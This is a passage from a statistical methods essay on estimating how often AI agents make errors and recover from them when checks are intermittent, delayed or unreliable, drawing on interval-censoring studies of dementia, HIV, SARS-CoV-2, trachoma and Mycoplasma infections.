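[(1 − r)^(d−1) × r] / (1 − r)^a = (1 − r)^(d−a−1) × r.

In the example, a = 3 and d = 7, so the contribution is 0.75³ × 0.25, which is the probability of recovering on the fourth step after the check. The estimate over all the errors is again 0.25, from 377 recoveries in about 1,510 steps.

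If the recovery rate is constant, only d − a matters, which is the number of steps from the check to the recovery. Delayed entry is then the same as starting the clock at the surfacing step, so we don't need the onset. If the rate changes with the age of the error, we need the onset to know which ages the observed steps cover. The error above would count towards the recovery rate only at ages 4 to 7, and a wrong onset would shift it to the wrong ages.

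Studies of ageing need the same correction, because people can join only if they are alive and healthy. *Joint model for interval-censored semi-competing events and longitudinal data* (Courcoul, Helmer and colleagues, 2024) divides each person's likelihood by the probability of reaching the age of entry alive and without dementia. The *SmoothHazard* package also allows for delayed entry. Neither method can estimate how many agent errors began and ended between checks, because correcting for delayed entry leaves out everything that happened before an error could be seen.

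### The full likelihood

To recover the missing errors, we have to use the checks that passed as well as those that failed. Let q be the chance per step that an error begins, and suppose a check fails after k steps and the agent recovers m steps later. If errors are rare, this sequence has a probability of about

q × [1 + (1 − r) + … + (1 − r)^(k−1)] × (1 − r)^(m−1) × r.

The sum in the square brackets, about 3.77 in our example, covers every step at which the error could have begun, so the analyst doesn't have to choose one. A stretch that passes both checks contributes the remaining probability, about 1 − 3.77q, which includes the chance that the agent made an error and repaired it before the second check.

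Suppose 377 of 10,000 stretches that began on track end in a failed check, and the recoveries after those checks give r = 0.25. Dividing the share of failed checks, 0.0377, by 3.77 gives an onset rate of 1.0% per step, or 1,000 errors in 100,000 steps. Counting only the 377 errors found would give 0.38% per step.

A mistake in the recovery rate carries over into the onset rate. If the analyst had used 0.16, the rate from the true onsets, the sum would have been about 5.2 and the onset rate 0.7%. It is therefore better to estimate both rates together. *Likelihood for interval-censored observations from multi-state models* makes this point in general. A multi-state model splits into separate survival problems, one for each kind of move, under continuous observation but not with occasional checks. We could treat recovery separately in our example only because the log recorded every step after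 the error surfaced and the rate was constant. When recoveries are visible only at checks, the panel likelihood can estimate both rates together using transition probabilities.

### Looking only at failed runs

The choice of runs can distort the recovery rate even if every onset is known exactly, because a sample of only failed runs leaves out most of the errors that agents repaired.

Suppose again that an error has a 25% chance per step of being repaired and a 5% chance of becoming irreversible. Of 600 errors, agents repair 500, and the other 100 make their runs fail. Each error lasts 1/0.30 = 3.3 steps on average before either happens, so the 600 errors take up 2,000 steps in total. Dividing 500 and 100 by 2,000 gives the correct rates of 25% and 5%.

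Now suppose an analyst has only the 100 errors that caused failures. These errors also lasted 3.3 steps on average, because with constant rates the average length of an error doesn't depend on how it ends. The analyst would find no recoveries and 100 failures in 333 steps, and would estimate a recovery rate of zero and a 30% chance per step of irreversible failure. Without repairs, an error would take 20 steps on average to become irreversible. The errors in the failed runs became irreversible much sooner because agents usually repaired the slower ones before they reached that point.

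Zhao and colleagues found a median gap of one step between the decisive error and lock-in, but this figure comes from failed runs, so it is subject to this bias. It describes how quickly those runs were lost and doesn't show that an agent typically has only one step to repair an error. Using only repaired errors also distorts the estimate. In the example, this would give 500 recoveries and no failures in 1,667 steps, a recovery rate of 30% per step.

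Many failed runs contain earlier errors that the agent repaired, and including these reduces the bias. Some bias remains because a run that fails at its first error has no earlier repairs to include, and successful runs contribute no data. It is better to annotate some successful runs too. If annotators label every failed run and a random fifth of the successful ones, the analyst can count the errors, recoveries and steps in each labelled success five times. The weighted totals then estimate the totals for all runs, with much less work than labelling every run.

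### Dementia and death between visits

The calculations above rest on simple assumptions, but medical statisticians have tested similar mistakes in more realistic simulations. Dementia is a useful comparison because a patient's death between two visits can hide a case, just as a quick recovery can hide an agent's error.

Leffondré, Touraine and colleagues (2013), in *Interval-censored time-to-event and competing risk with death*, compared how well the illness-death model and the standard analysis estimate the effect of a risk factor. The standard analysis treats people who die without a diagnosis as censored at their last healthy visit. They concluded that the illness-death model is preferable if the visits are far apart and the factor also affects death. According to Bercu and colleagues, this work showed that the usual shortcut, which dates onset to the midpoint between visits for diagnosed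 people and censors everyone else at their last visit, biases both the incidence of dementia and its estimated links with risk factors.

Courcoul and colleagues measured how large such biases can be. They simulated 500 samples of 1,000 people for each of three scenarios and fitted two models to every sample. One model used the intervals. The other, naive model placed dementia onset at the midpoint for people with a diagnosis and assumed that everyone who died without a diagnosis never had dementia.

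The worst result was for the effect of visit-to-visit variability in blood pressure on death without dementia. In the scenario with the strongest effects, the true effect was 0.20 on a logarithmic scale, so each extra unit of variability multiplied the death rate by 1.22. The naive model's estimates averaged 0.81, a multiplier of 2.25, and its 95% confidence intervals contained the true value in only 1.6% of samples. The estimates from the model that used the onset intervals averaged 0.13, and its confidence intervals contained the true value in 94.2% of samples.

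Unrecorded dementia explains most of this error. In that scenario, people with variable blood pressure were more likely to develop dementia and, once they had it, more likely to die before the next visit. The naive model counted these as deaths without dementia and attributed them directly to blood pressure. It also underestimated the effect of blood pressure on dementia, estimating it as 0.58 instead of 0.80. Similarly, if a tool led agents into errors that ended their runs before the next check, the tool would appear to crash healthy runs.

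The naive model did better when the effects were closer to those in a real French cohort, and its confidence intervals for the three effects of this variability had about the right coverage. But it still underestimated how strongly the trend in blood pressure affected death without dementia, at −0.29 instead of −0.40, and the error grew when the visits were four years apart. In the worst case above, the model that used the intervals had a standard error of about 0.39, so a single sample of 1,000 people would give only a rough estimate of that effect. The naive model's standard error was smaller, at 0.16, but misleading.

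Using the date of diagnosis instead of the midpoint causes a similar problem. *Discrimination performance in illness-death models with interval-censored disease data* (Spreafico, Rueten-Budde and colleagues, 2026) simulated patients whose death rate rose 11.2-fold when their disease began. A standard model that treated the disease as starting at diagnosis underestimated this increase, and the bias grew as the gap between visits increased from 3 to 12 months. The model counted sick patients as healthy until they were diagnosed, so deaths from undiagnosed disease raised the apparent death rate of the healthy.

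They also measured how well disease status separates patients who die at a given time from those who survive, on a scale where 0.5 is no better than chance. The true value after one year was 0.71. With yearly visits, the standard model gave 0.50 because no one was diagnosed before the first visit. Increasing the sample from 400 to 2,000 patients barely changed the average estimates. For agents, using the surfacing step can therefore give the right recovery rate and still understate how much more often runs crash when they are in error.

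### When only the clock is wrong

The dementia studies combine errors in onset time with missing cases. *Data-driven simulations to assess the impact of study imperfections* comes closer to isolating the effect of the onset errors. It examines whether older people who have taken benzodiazepines, a type of sedative, in the past two weeks are more likely to have a temporary problem with memory or concentration. At visits about three months apart, participants reported any such problem since the last visit, so the data could include problems that had already passed.

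The published analysis uses synthetic data modelled on a real cohort, with 1,250 people and 285 events. Placing the events at midpoints gave a hazard ratio of 1.47, meaning a 47% higher rate of problems after recent use, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.09 to 2.00. This suggests that the drug is harmful. Placing them at the visits gave a ratio of 1.21, with an interval of 0.87 to 1.68, which includes 1, so the drug could have no effect.

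To test which method was more accurate, the researchers simulated 1,000 data sets for each of several known hazard ratios. Both methods underestimated every real effect. With a true ratio of 2.0, midpoints gave about 1.67 and visit dates about 1.55. When there was no real effect, neither method showed one. A wrong date often falls in a period when the person's drug use was different, which weakens the apparent link. A wrong onset would similarly weaken the apparent link between agents' errors and anything that changes during a run, such as the tool in use.

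The researchers also placed the events on random days within their intervals and repeated the analysis 1,000 times. The average ratio was 1.36, between the two original estimates, even though both were probably too low. Repeating the analysis this way measures how much the result depends on the guessed onsets, but it can't detect a bias that all the guesses share.

### Two clearance rates for one infection

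Two studies of the bacterium *Mycoplasma genitalium* seemed to give contradictory recovery rates. Smieszek and White (2016) compared them in *Apparently-Different Clearance Rates from Cohort Studies of Mycoplasma genitalium Are Consistent*. One study followed female students in London, who took a second test after a median of 16 months. The other followed female sex workers in Uganda, who had visits every three months.

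Nobody knew when the infections found at the first test had begun. Smieszek and White assumed a constant clearance rate, so they could time clearance from that test, just as an agent's recovery can be timed from the step where its error surfaces. Their model also allowed women to clear the infection and catch it again between tests. The London data gave a clearance rate of 0.80 per year, or an average infection of 15 months. The Ugandan data gave 3.44 per year, or 3.5 months, and the confidence intervals did not overlap.

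Reinfection alone could not explain the gap. Even if every student in the lower-risk group who tested positive twice had been reinfected by a steady partner, the highest clearance rate compatible with the London data was 2.06 per year, while the lowest for Uganda was 2.67. But the Ugandan study used a different kind of swab and stored its samples at a higher temperature, so its tests may have missed more infections. When Smieszek and White fixed the clearance rate at the London value and let the accuracy of the Ugandan tests vary, the best fit was a test that found 56% of infections.

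By a rough calculation, if the clearance rate is 0.80 per year, 82% of infections last at least three months. If the test finds 56% of those, only 46% of the women will test positive again, so the clearance rate will appear to be 3.1 per year. A simple curve fitted to the Ugandan results gives 3.14.

Repeat tests also support this explanation. Of the Ugandan women who seemed to have cleared the infection, 39% tested positive again within three to six months. This fits the model with the less accurate test, while models with faster clearance and a better test predicted significantly fewer repeat positives. However, no one measured the test's accuracy directly, and the Ugandan women may also have received more antibiotics. The two data sets are therefore consistent with a single clearance rate but don't prove it.

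If two teams report very different recovery rates for similar agents, it is worth modelling how each team found its errors before concluding that the agents differ. A flawed check that passes wrong work is especially misleading, because it makes the agent appear to have recovered.

### When a guess does little harm

Using midpoints need not bias the estimated share of cases that occur by the end of a study. *Estimation of colorectal adenoma recurrence with dependent censoring* tests this for the share of patients whose adenomas, growths that can become cancerous, return within three years. It simulated 500 data sets, each with 200 patients who were examined once, at three years or earlier. The true share was 49.5%. When the timing of early examinations was unrelated to risk, midpoints gave between 48.0% and 48.5%, and the confidence intervals had close to the intended coverage.

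In these simulations, no adenoma disappeared before the doctor checked for it. The share of agent runs that ever go wrong can be estimated as safely only if errors also last until a check finds them. If agents often repair errors before a check, using midpoints as onset times can't correct for the runs that went wrong and recovered unseen.

The timing of the examinations mattered just as much. When patients' risk of recurrence also affected when they were examined, the midpoint estimates fell to between 42.1% and 45.6%. Turnbull's estimator did slightly worse, at 40.7% to 44.7%, although it uses the intervals themselves instead of a guessed time. Grouping patients by factors that predicted both recurrence and early examination brought the estimates back to between 45.7% and 48.3%.

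The gap between checks matters most when estimating a recovery rate. If each error is assumed to start midway between the last clean check and the check that found it, the estimated rate is r/(1 + kr/2), where r is the true rate per step and k is the number of steps between checks. This estimate is within 10% of the true rate only if the gap is less than about a fifth of the average length of an error. If errors last 50 steps on average, a check every 10 steps finds 91% of them, and the estimated recovery rate is 1.8% per step instead of 2%. If errors last 4 steps on average, the gap would have to be shorter than one step to keep the estimate within 10%.

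## What changes if recovery becomes less likely the longer an error lasts?

Counting time from the surfacing step gives the right recovery rate only if that rate is constant. Suppose instead that half of an agent's errors are slips, such as a click on the wrong field, and the agent has a 0.5 probability of recovering from each slip at every step. The other half are misunderstandings that it never corrects.

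If someone checks every ten steps, then out of every 1,000 errors, the checks find all 500 permanent ones but only about 100 of the 500 slips, because the agent has already repaired the rest. About 83% of the errors found are therefore permanent, and the agent seems to recover from 17% of its errors when it really recovers from 50%.

The recovery rates are also wrong, whichever step after the check we look at.

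| Steps since the clock started | Rate from onset, all errors | Rate from surfacing, errors found |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25% | 8.3% |
| 2 | 17% | 4.5% |
| 3 | 10% | 2.4% |
| 4 | 5.6% | 1.2% |

Both columns fall because the slips disappear first and leave the permanent errors behind. No individual error becomes harder to repair.

If an analyst fits one constant recovery rate to the errors found, the estimate depends on how long the runs continue. It is 3.6% per step if the logs stop 5 steps after the check, but 1.0% if they stop after 20, because the permanent errors keep adding steps but no recoveries.

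### Why the age of an error matters

If we knew when each error began, delayed entry would solve this problem. Of the 1,000 errors, 100 begin at the step of a check, so we can follow them from the start. The agent repairs 25 of them at the next step, which gives the correct rate of 25%. The other 75 then enter their second step, along with 75 errors that began one step before their check and were still open at the check. The agent repairs 25 of these 150, or 17%, which is also correct. Repeating this for later steps gives the whole first column of the table and the correct share of errors repaired.

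The calculation works only because we put each error in the row for its true age, which the log doesn't show. If we date every onset five steps before the check, at the midpoint, we have no data for an error's first five steps. We then treat the 8.3% rate just after surfacing as the rate at the sixth step, where the true rate is 1.5%.

A model in which the chance of leaving a state depends on the time already spent there is called semi-Markov. In place of one recovery rate r, it has a rate r(a) for each age a. The probability that an error lasts more than d steps is then

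S(d) = (1 − r(1)) × (1 − r(2)) × … × (1 − r(d)).

In the example, S(d) falls quickly from 1 towards 0.5 and then stays there.

### When both ends are uncertain

Often we know neither end of an error exactly. Suppose a run passes a check at step L, fails at R, fails for the last time at U and passes again at V. If this was a single error, it began at some step b in (L, R] and ended in (U, V]. We add up the probabilities for every possible onset:

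likelihood = sum over b from L + 1 to R of g(b) × [S(U − b) − S(V − b)],

where g(b) is the probability that an error begins at step b. If the run ended while the error was still open, we leave out the second term in the brackets. For a run that passes at step 10, fails at 20 and passes at 30, the error may have lasted anywhere from 1 to 19 steps.

This approach comes from AIDS research. De Gruttola and Lagakos (1989), in *Analysis of Doubly-Censored Survival Data, with Application to AIDS*, studied how long AIDS takes to develop when the date of HIV infection is known only to lie in an interval. Their method estimates the distribution of infection dates and the distribution of durations together. Lam (1997), in *The Analysis of Doubly Censored Survival Data*, explains that it extends Turnbull's sharing procedure. The method shares each person's weight among all pairs of infection date and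 duration that fit the observations. The midpoint method is the special case in which all of g's weight is on the middle of the interval. McVittie's R package *doubcens* (2017) implements the method of De Gruttola and Lagakos.

Estimating both distributions without assuming a shape for either requires a lot of data. Lam gives the example of one person infected in year 6, 7, 8 or 9 and diagnosed in year 15. The duration could be 9, 8, 7 or 6 years, and an estimate that puts all the probability on any one of these pairs of infection year and duration fits perfectly. A second person can rule out some of the pairs but may still leave more than one solution. According to *Estimation of the incubation time distribution* (2023), when the start and end are each known only to within an interval, it is also harder to say under what conditions such an estimate will approach the truth as the data grow.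 For a few hundred agent runs, it is more realistic to use a model with only a few parameters, such as a share of permanent errors and one recovery rate for the rest.

Most of these methods also assume that an error's duration doesn't depend on when it began. This may be wrong for agents, since an error in the plan at step 2 could be harder to repair than a typing error at step 40. *Bayesian semiparametric inference for multivariate doubly-interval-censored data* (2011) describes a model without this assumption.

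### How the assumed onsets change the answer

The choice of g can matter more than anything else in the analysis. In the two-kinds example, about 100 of the 600 errors found at each check end in recovery, and the number of these that have not yet recovered halves at every step after the check. An analyst could correctly conclude that slips have a recovery rate of 0.5. But finding the share of slips among all errors also requires working out how many slips recovered before the check, which depends on when errors begin.

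| Assumed onset within the ten steps | Estimated share of errors that are repairable |
|---|---|
| Any step equally likely | 50% |
| Only the last five steps | 34% |
| Only the first five steps | 94% |

All three rows fit the same 600 errors equally well. If errors begin early in the interval, the agent has recovered from nearly every slip by the time of the check, so a very large number must have occurred for 100 to remain.

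Lam tried a similar comparison on real data from a study of gay men in Amsterdam. Many of the men already had HIV when they joined around 1985, and they could have been infected at any time since about 1980. Lam assumed three different patterns for the infection dates, one nearly even over those first years and two with rapid early growth. The median time to AIDS was 9.1, 8.2 and 9.1 years, respectively. The time by which three quarters had developed AIDS varied more, from 12.0 to 14.1 years.

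The HIV results are less sensitive because AIDS takes much longer to develop than the few years of doubt about the infection date, and because HIV infections don't disappear before a test. An agent's slip that lasts two steps within a ten-step interval between checks is much shorter than the doubt about when it began, and it can disappear before the next check.

Lam notes that only more data could show which infection pattern was right, and turns to CD4 counts, which measure a type of immune cell and fall as the infection progresses. Some agent errors also leave evidence of how long they have lasted. In the git run, the number of pages in the wrong folder would have given a rough idea of how long the agent had been working there.

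### Infections that come and go between tests

SARS-CoV-2 is closer to the agent case, because a person can catch the virus and clear it between two tests. *Estimating the duration of RT-PCR positivity for SARS-CoV-2* (Blake, Birrell and colleagues, 2025) used a British survey that tested people weekly for their first month and every four weeks after that. During two months of 2020, the survey detected 4,800 infections with a negative test on either side among 437,590 participants.

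Their likelihood sums over possible onsets in the same way as the one above. They treated every day as an equally likely start, which was reasonable because they chose a period when the share of people infected was steady at about 1%. They also accounted for infections that no test found by using each participant's test dates to calculate the chance of missing one.

Even so, the survey could not determine how long short infections lasted. With weekly tests, one positive between two negatives fits an infection of any length from 1 to 13 days. When Blake and colleagues barely constrained the total number of infections, the model gave a median duration of five days, which they considered implausible, and a huge number of very short, undetected infections. The model gave plausible results only after they supplied an outside estimate of the total, equivalent to about 25,000 infections among the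 participants. They also used a smaller study with daily tests to inform the first three weeks. The mean duration was then 21.2 days, with a 95% interval of 20.5 to 21.9.

They could not explain why the outside total was necessary, since the method had worked without it in simulations. But the problem mainly affected the first four weeks. The share of infections lasting 50 days or more, 5.3% in the final estimate, was not very sensitive to these choices. Infrequent checks of agents would probably also measure long errors fairly well and short errors poorly. Checking every step in a small set of runs could supply the missing data on short errors.

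The final estimates also suggest that the recovery rate falls as an infection goes on. About 72% of infections were still detectable at day 12, 24% at day 26 and 1.5% at day 88. On average, 7.5% of the remaining infections cleared each day between the first two dates, and 4.4% between the last two. The rate may fall because some people clear the virus more slowly than others, and Blake and colleagues mention older people and those with other illnesses.

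A wrong duration also leads to a wrong onset rate, because the number of new infections is roughly the number of people infected divided by the average duration. *The cumulative incidence and infection hospitalisation risk of SARS-CoV-2 by variant* (2026) used the same survey but measured durations from the first positive test and treated only the end of each infection as interval-censored. It estimated that 23.0% of people in England caught the virus while the Delta variant was dominant. The estimate rose to 35.1% with durations from near-daily tests run by the US National Basketball Association. For the later Omicron variants, the choice of durations made almost no difference.

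The basketball figures for Delta came from only 238 people, who were not a random sample, so the gap doesn't measure the effect of the testing schedule alone. Blake and colleagues say a similar analysis, which counts time from detection, has "competing biases". It misses short infections, and it leaves out the days before detection. These two biases cancel only if the clearance rate is constant.

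### Time since a stroke

The effect of elapsed time is especially hard to estimate when the onset is uncertain. *A semi-Markov model for stroke with piecewise-constant hazards* (Kapetanakis, Matthews and Hout, 2012) examines how the risk of death changes with time since a first stroke. Interviews about two years apart showed only the interval in which a stroke happened, so the likelihood covers all its possible dates. For people who had a stroke before their first interview, the model needed an age at which everyone was assumed to be healthy, and it replaced the unknown date with an expected one.

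In simulations, the true death rate fell by 10.4% with each year since the stroke. When people were assumed to be healthy at an age about 6 years before their first interview, the estimates implied a fall of 9.7% on average. When the gap was about 35 years, they implied a fall of 8.3%. On the scale of the model's coefficients, these are biases of 8% and 21%, larger than for any other effect in the same simulations. The two scenarios differed in other ways, but smaller simulations that changed only the assumed age confirmed that a shorter gap reduces the bias.

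In real data from 2,316 people in Newcastle, time since the stroke had almost no estimated effect on the death rate. The 95% interval ran from a 2% yearly fall to a 2% yearly rise. Earlier research had found a higher risk of death in the first months after a stroke. Interviews two years apart can easily miss a danger that passes in months, and the model assumes that the effect of time is equally strong in every year. An agent's recovery rate could similarly drop within the first three steps and look flat to someone who checks every 20 steps.

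### Two groups of trachoma infections

People recover from trachoma, an eye infection that can cause blindness, and can catch it again. *Dynamics of trachoma infection in West Africa* (Carson, Crellen and colleagues, 2026) fitted a semi-Markov model to tests taken every two weeks for six months in two Gambian villages. Many people were already infected at the first test, so the model corrects for the excess of long infections among them.

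Carson and colleagues estimate that a first infection takes 37 weeks to clear on average, compared with 6.2 weeks for later ones. In their model, infections in both groups become more likely to clear over time. But the clearance rate for the two groups combined would eventually fall, because after a few months almost all the remaining infections would be first infections. The rate in pooled data can therefore fall even when it is rising in every individual case.

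The difference between the groups is less certain than it looks from the two averages, because nobody recorded who had been infected before. The model inferred this partly from age and partly from how long each infection lasted. It also required first infections to last longer on average. Carson and colleagues acknowledge that some people with unusually slow recoveries may be in the wrong group.

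### Do agents' errors behave this way?

Recovery times in ReInBench do not fit a single constant rate. The median recovery takes two steps, so at a constant rate only about one recovery in a thousand would take more than 20 steps and practically none would take 78, yet the longest recovery on a desktop task did. The rate must differ between errors or fall as errors get older.

Either explanation is plausible. In the git run, one command at step 3 could have moved the agent into the right folder. By step 22, it would also have had to move every page it had written, so that error did become harder to repair. But a mix of easy and hard errors can also make recovery less likely the longer an error lasts, even if no single error becomes harder to repair.

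Some results from Duan and colleagues point towards a mix of easy and hard errors. After an agent had recovered from one error, it recovered from 76.0% of later errors of the same type in the same run, but from only 47.5% of later errors of a different type. They suggest that the agent learns from its first recovery. But an error type the agent has already repaired is also more likely to be an easy one, which would produce a gap even without learning. The three models they compared on desktop tasks differed widely in how many errors they repaired, but each had a median recovery time of two steps. This would make sense if a better model can repair more kinds of error but isn't much faster at repairing each one.

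These medians cover only errors that ended in recovery, so they can't show how the recovery rate changes with an error's age. In the two-kinds example, the median time among recovered errors is one step, even though half of all errors last forever. On web tasks in ReInBench, two thirds of the errors were still open when the run ended. Annotators marked the onsets of these errors too, so the first improvement would be to count each one as open at every age it reached. Dividing the recoveries at each age by the errors still open at that age would then give the recovery rate by age, at least for errors the annotators noticed.

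That curve still couldn't separate the two explanations, because an agent whose recovery rate really fell from 25% to 17% to 10% for every error would produce exactly the same durations as the mix of slips and permanent errors. Splitting the errors by type, task and model would help. If the rate is nearly flat within each group, a mix explains most of the fall. A rate that still falls wouldn't settle the question, because the groups could be too broad.

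A better test would be to save the state of a run just after an error begins, including everything in the agent's context, and let the agent continue from there 100 times. If the errors are a mix of recoverable and permanent ones, about half of the saved errors would have a steady recovery rate of 50% per step, and the other half would have no recoveries. If errors instead become harder to recover from the longer they last, the recovery rate for each saved error would fall as its continuations went on. The saved errors should come from runs in which every step was examined, because errors found at occasional checks would include too many permanent ones.

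If errors do become harder to recover from the longer they last, a further experiment could show why. Once an agent has been in error for ten steps, researchers could give its files to a copy that has no memory of those steps. If the copy recovers as often as an agent with a new error, the original agent's memory of those steps was the obstacle. If the copy recovers no more often than the original, damage to the files is the more likely cause.

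How much an early check helps depends on why recovery becomes less likely. If errors become harder to repair over time, alerting the agent sooner should raise the share it repairs. If the agent can't repair some errors even at the start, an earlier alert prevents wasted steps, but the agent will probably still need outside help with those errors.

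## What if checks are prompted by trouble, or pass work that is already wrong?

The methods so far mostly assume that a hidden error doesn't affect when the next check happens, and that every check gives the right answer. Agents' own tests often violate both assumptions, because an agent tends to run a test when something looks odd, and the test may pass code that is already broken.

### When the timing can be ignored

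We can ignore when a check happens if its timing depends only on earlier results and not on what has happened since. In *Independence conditions and the analysis of life history studies with intermittent observation*, Cook and Lawless (2021) call such checks conditionally independent, building on conditions that Grüger and colleagues set out in 1991.

| Check | Can we ignore its timing? |
|---|---|
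| A test suite that runs every ten steps | Yes, because the schedule is the same for every run |
| A recheck five steps after a failed test | Yes, because it depends only on an earlier result |
| A test at the end of each subtask | Only if hidden errors don't make subtasks longer or shorter |
| A test the agent runs because its output looks odd | Probably not, because a hidden error may have caused the odd output |
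| An error message from a command | No, because the error itself produces it |

Checking must not change the process either, as it does when a clinic visit leads to treatment or an agent sees a failing test. Running the test on a copy of the files and hiding the result from the agent avoids this problem.

Lydeamore and colleagues checked whether skin sores had prompted children's clinic visits. After a visit at which a child had no sores, the average gap before the next visit was 27.2 days if the child had sores by then and 23.2 days if not. If sores brought children in sooner, they would have expected the opposite. However, a longer gap gives a child more time to catch an infection, so sores should be more common after longer gaps even when they don't prompt visits. This could hide a moderate amount of prompting. They assumed that the timing of visits could be ignored, but acknowledged that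 this assumption might not hold.

### How far prompted checks distort the rates

Cook and Lawless measured the damage in simulations of 1,000 people who could repeatedly fall ill and recover. Each person had a visit scheduled half a unit of time after their previous one, unless their condition brought them in earlier. Early visits were ten times as frequent when people were ill as when they were healthy.

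An analysis that ignored the reasons for visits overestimated the rate of falling ill by about 33% and underestimated the recovery rate by about 26%. In all 500 repetitions, the 95% confidence intervals for both rates missed the true values. The estimated rates imply that people are ill 26% of the time, but the true figure is 17%. Because illness triggers visits, people are ill at more of them than they would be on a fixed schedule, which makes illness appear more common and longer-lasting than it is. Agents that test their work mainly when it looks wrong would similarly appear to make more errors and repair them more slowly than they really do.

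The bias was smaller in a simulated disease that could only get worse, where the first rate was about 5% too high and the second about 16% too low. Recovery therefore makes prompted checks more of a problem, which matters for studies of agents because agents can recover from errors.

Prompting does not always matter much in practice. Cook and Lawless also analysed joint damage in patients at a Toronto arthritis clinic. The estimated rate of visits prompted by the disease rose from 0.30 per year for patients with no damaged joints to 0.50 for those with three or more. A statistical test gave strong evidence that visit times depended on the damage, but allowing for the prompted visits barely changed the results. For example, the rate of first joint damage in the early years after diagnosis went from 0.046 to 0.045 per year. The visit rates differed much less between states than in the simulations,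 and only about a third of the visits counted as prompted.

The clinic had not recorded why patients came, so Cook and Lawless had to guess from long gaps between visits and from blood tests that showed inflammation. Agent logs are often more informative, since the agent's reasoning just before a test may explain why the agent ran it. An analyst may not need to label every run. In another simulation, the reasons for visits were known for only a quarter of people, and the standard errors of the illness and recovery rates rose by less than 5%. If no reasons are known, it may be impossible to estimate all the rates.

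### Sicker patients, shorter gaps

If runs in trouble are checked more often, that doesn't prove that hidden errors prompted the checks. *Multi-state Models For Disease Histories Based On Longitudinal Data* (Wiegrebe, Piller and colleagues, 2025) studied chronic kidney disease in 142,667 participants of the UK Biobank, a large British health study. The median gap between measurements was 1.46 years for healthy people, 0.68 for those with mild disease and 0.27 for those with severe disease.

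A doctor who has just found severe disease will book an earlier follow-up. The timing of that visit depends only on a known result, so it meets the condition. The condition fails only if patients come in early because of something that has happened since their last measurement. The median gaps don't show which is happening, because both make gaps shorter for sicker patients.

Wiegrebe and colleagues suggest reducing any bias by adding features of the visits to the model, such as how many a person has had or the average time between them. For their own check, they instead compared results with disease onset placed at the midpoint and at the end of each interval, and found similar effects for the risk factors. Both versions use the same visit times, so the comparison can't show whether the timing of visits biased the results.

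For agents, the number of past tests could help separate runs that are tested often from those that are tested rarely. The count wouldn't correct for a test that the agent ran because of an error it made two steps earlier.

### Errors that announce themselves

A traceback, the message Python prints when a program crashes, can appear at any step after an error begins, so treating it as a scheduled check that failed is wrong. Each earlier step without a traceback is also evidence that the error had not yet begun, because an error could have produced one there.

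The strength of that evidence depends on the surfacing rate, the chance per step that a hidden error becomes visible. At a rate of 0.1, an error has a 35% chance of staying hidden for ten steps (0.9^10). Suppose also that agents go wrong at 3% of steps and never recover, and that an error can't surface until the step after it begins. Ten steps after a passed check, a run has a 26% chance of having gone wrong. If no error has surfaced in that time, the chance falls to 18%.

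We can't determine both rates from error messages alone, however many logs we have. With an onset rate of 3% and a surfacing rate of 10%, the first message comes after 43 steps on average, 33 on track and 10 with a hidden error. If we swap the two rates, the agent goes wrong after 10 steps on average and the error stays hidden for 33. The distribution of times to the first message is the same in both cases.

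A single scheduled check would distinguish the two cases. In both, about 90% of runs have produced no message by step 10. A reliable check of these runs would find an error in 18% of them in the first case and 61% in the second.

Cancer screening has the same structure. Doctors find some tumours at a scheduled scan, and others when symptoms appear between scans. Models of screening therefore include a stage in which a scan could detect the tumour but the patient has no symptoms. The scans show how many people are in this stage, and the cancers found between scans help show how quickly people leave it.

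### A separate state for noticed errors

For agents, we can split "in error" into a hidden and a noticed state, with errors moving from the first to the second at the surfacing rate. The recovery rate can then change once an error is noticed. The table uses the earlier example of an agent that, at each step, repairs 10% of hidden errors and 40% of noticed ones. For simplicity, it leaves out irreversible failure.

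| State now | On track at the next step | Hidden error at the next step | Noticed error at the next step |
|---|---|---|---|
| On track | 0.97 | 0.03 | 0 |
| Hidden error | 0.10 | 0.80 | 0.10 |
| Noticed error | 0.40 | 0 | 0.60 |

This agent repairs half its errors before they surface, because a hidden error is equally likely to end in either way at each step.

While no message appears, the run is either on track or in hidden error. We can calculate the probability of any stretch without a message from the four entries for moves within and between these two states. If a run passes a check at step 10, its next record contributes one of the following to the likelihood.

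| What the log shows next | Probability |
|---|---|
| No message, and a scheduled check at step 20 passes | 0.807 |
| No message, and a scheduled check at step 20 finds an error | 0.116 |
| The first message appears at step 20 | 0.011 |
| No message by step 20, where a step limit ends the run | 0.923 |

The third row is the probability of hidden error after nine silent steps (0.114) times the surfacing rate (0.1). The fourth is the sum of the first two, because nobody knows which state the run was in.

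Cook and Lawless do the equivalent calculation in continuous time, and their joint model allows healthy people to make prompted visits too. A model of agents' own tests needs to allow for this as well, since output can look odd when nothing is wrong. In simulations, Cook and Lawless's model removed almost all the bias, and its 95% confidence intervals for the illness and recovery rates contained the true values about 96% of the time.

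In those simulations, however, the data matched the joint model's assumptions. When the rate of prompted visits instead depended on how long a person had been ill or on the time since the last visit, the estimates were biased again, although not by much if the departure from those assumptions was mild. An agent might likewise become more suspicious the longer an error lasts. Cook and Lawless recommend more frequent scheduled visits where a more complex model is too hard to fit.

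### False passes

When a check passes work that is already wrong, the recorded onset interval starts too late. Suppose each check independently has a 20% chance of missing an existing error, and errors last until a check finds them. The first check after onset then misses one error in five, and the intervals recorded for those errors don't contain the step where the error began.

The recorded interval can be later than the one in which the error occurred, but never earlier. With a check every ten steps, 80% of intervals are correct, 16% are ten steps late and 4% are at least twenty steps late. The average delay is 2.5 steps, and more runs won't reduce it.

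False passes can also make the estimated onset rate show a trend when the true rate is constant. If the true rate is 3% at every step, an analyst who trusts every pass would estimate the following rates.

| Steps | True onset rate | Estimated onset rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1–10 | 3.0% | 2.3% |
| 11–20 | 3.0% | 2.8% |
| 21–30 | 3.0% | 3.0% |

The first check misses a fifth of the early errors. Later checks also miss some new errors, but they mostly make up for this by catching older ones that earlier checks missed. The agent therefore appears safest at the start of a run, though the errors that ruin a run often begin then.

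The effect on the estimated recovery rate is worse. If an agent never repairs its errors but each check misses them 20% of the time, a fifth of failed checks will be followed by a pass. This looks like a recovery rate of about 2% per step with a check every ten steps, and about 11% with a check every two. Checking more often normally improves the estimates, but here it increases the bias because each check is another chance for a false pass. The Ugandan *Mycoplasma* study may have had the same problem.

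The assumption that misses are independent is often unrealistic for software. A test that never runs the faulty code will pass every time, and in the git run, a check of how the pages displayed could also pass every time. Repeating such a check adds no evidence, but each pass moves the recorded onset later.

### Allowing for wrong answers

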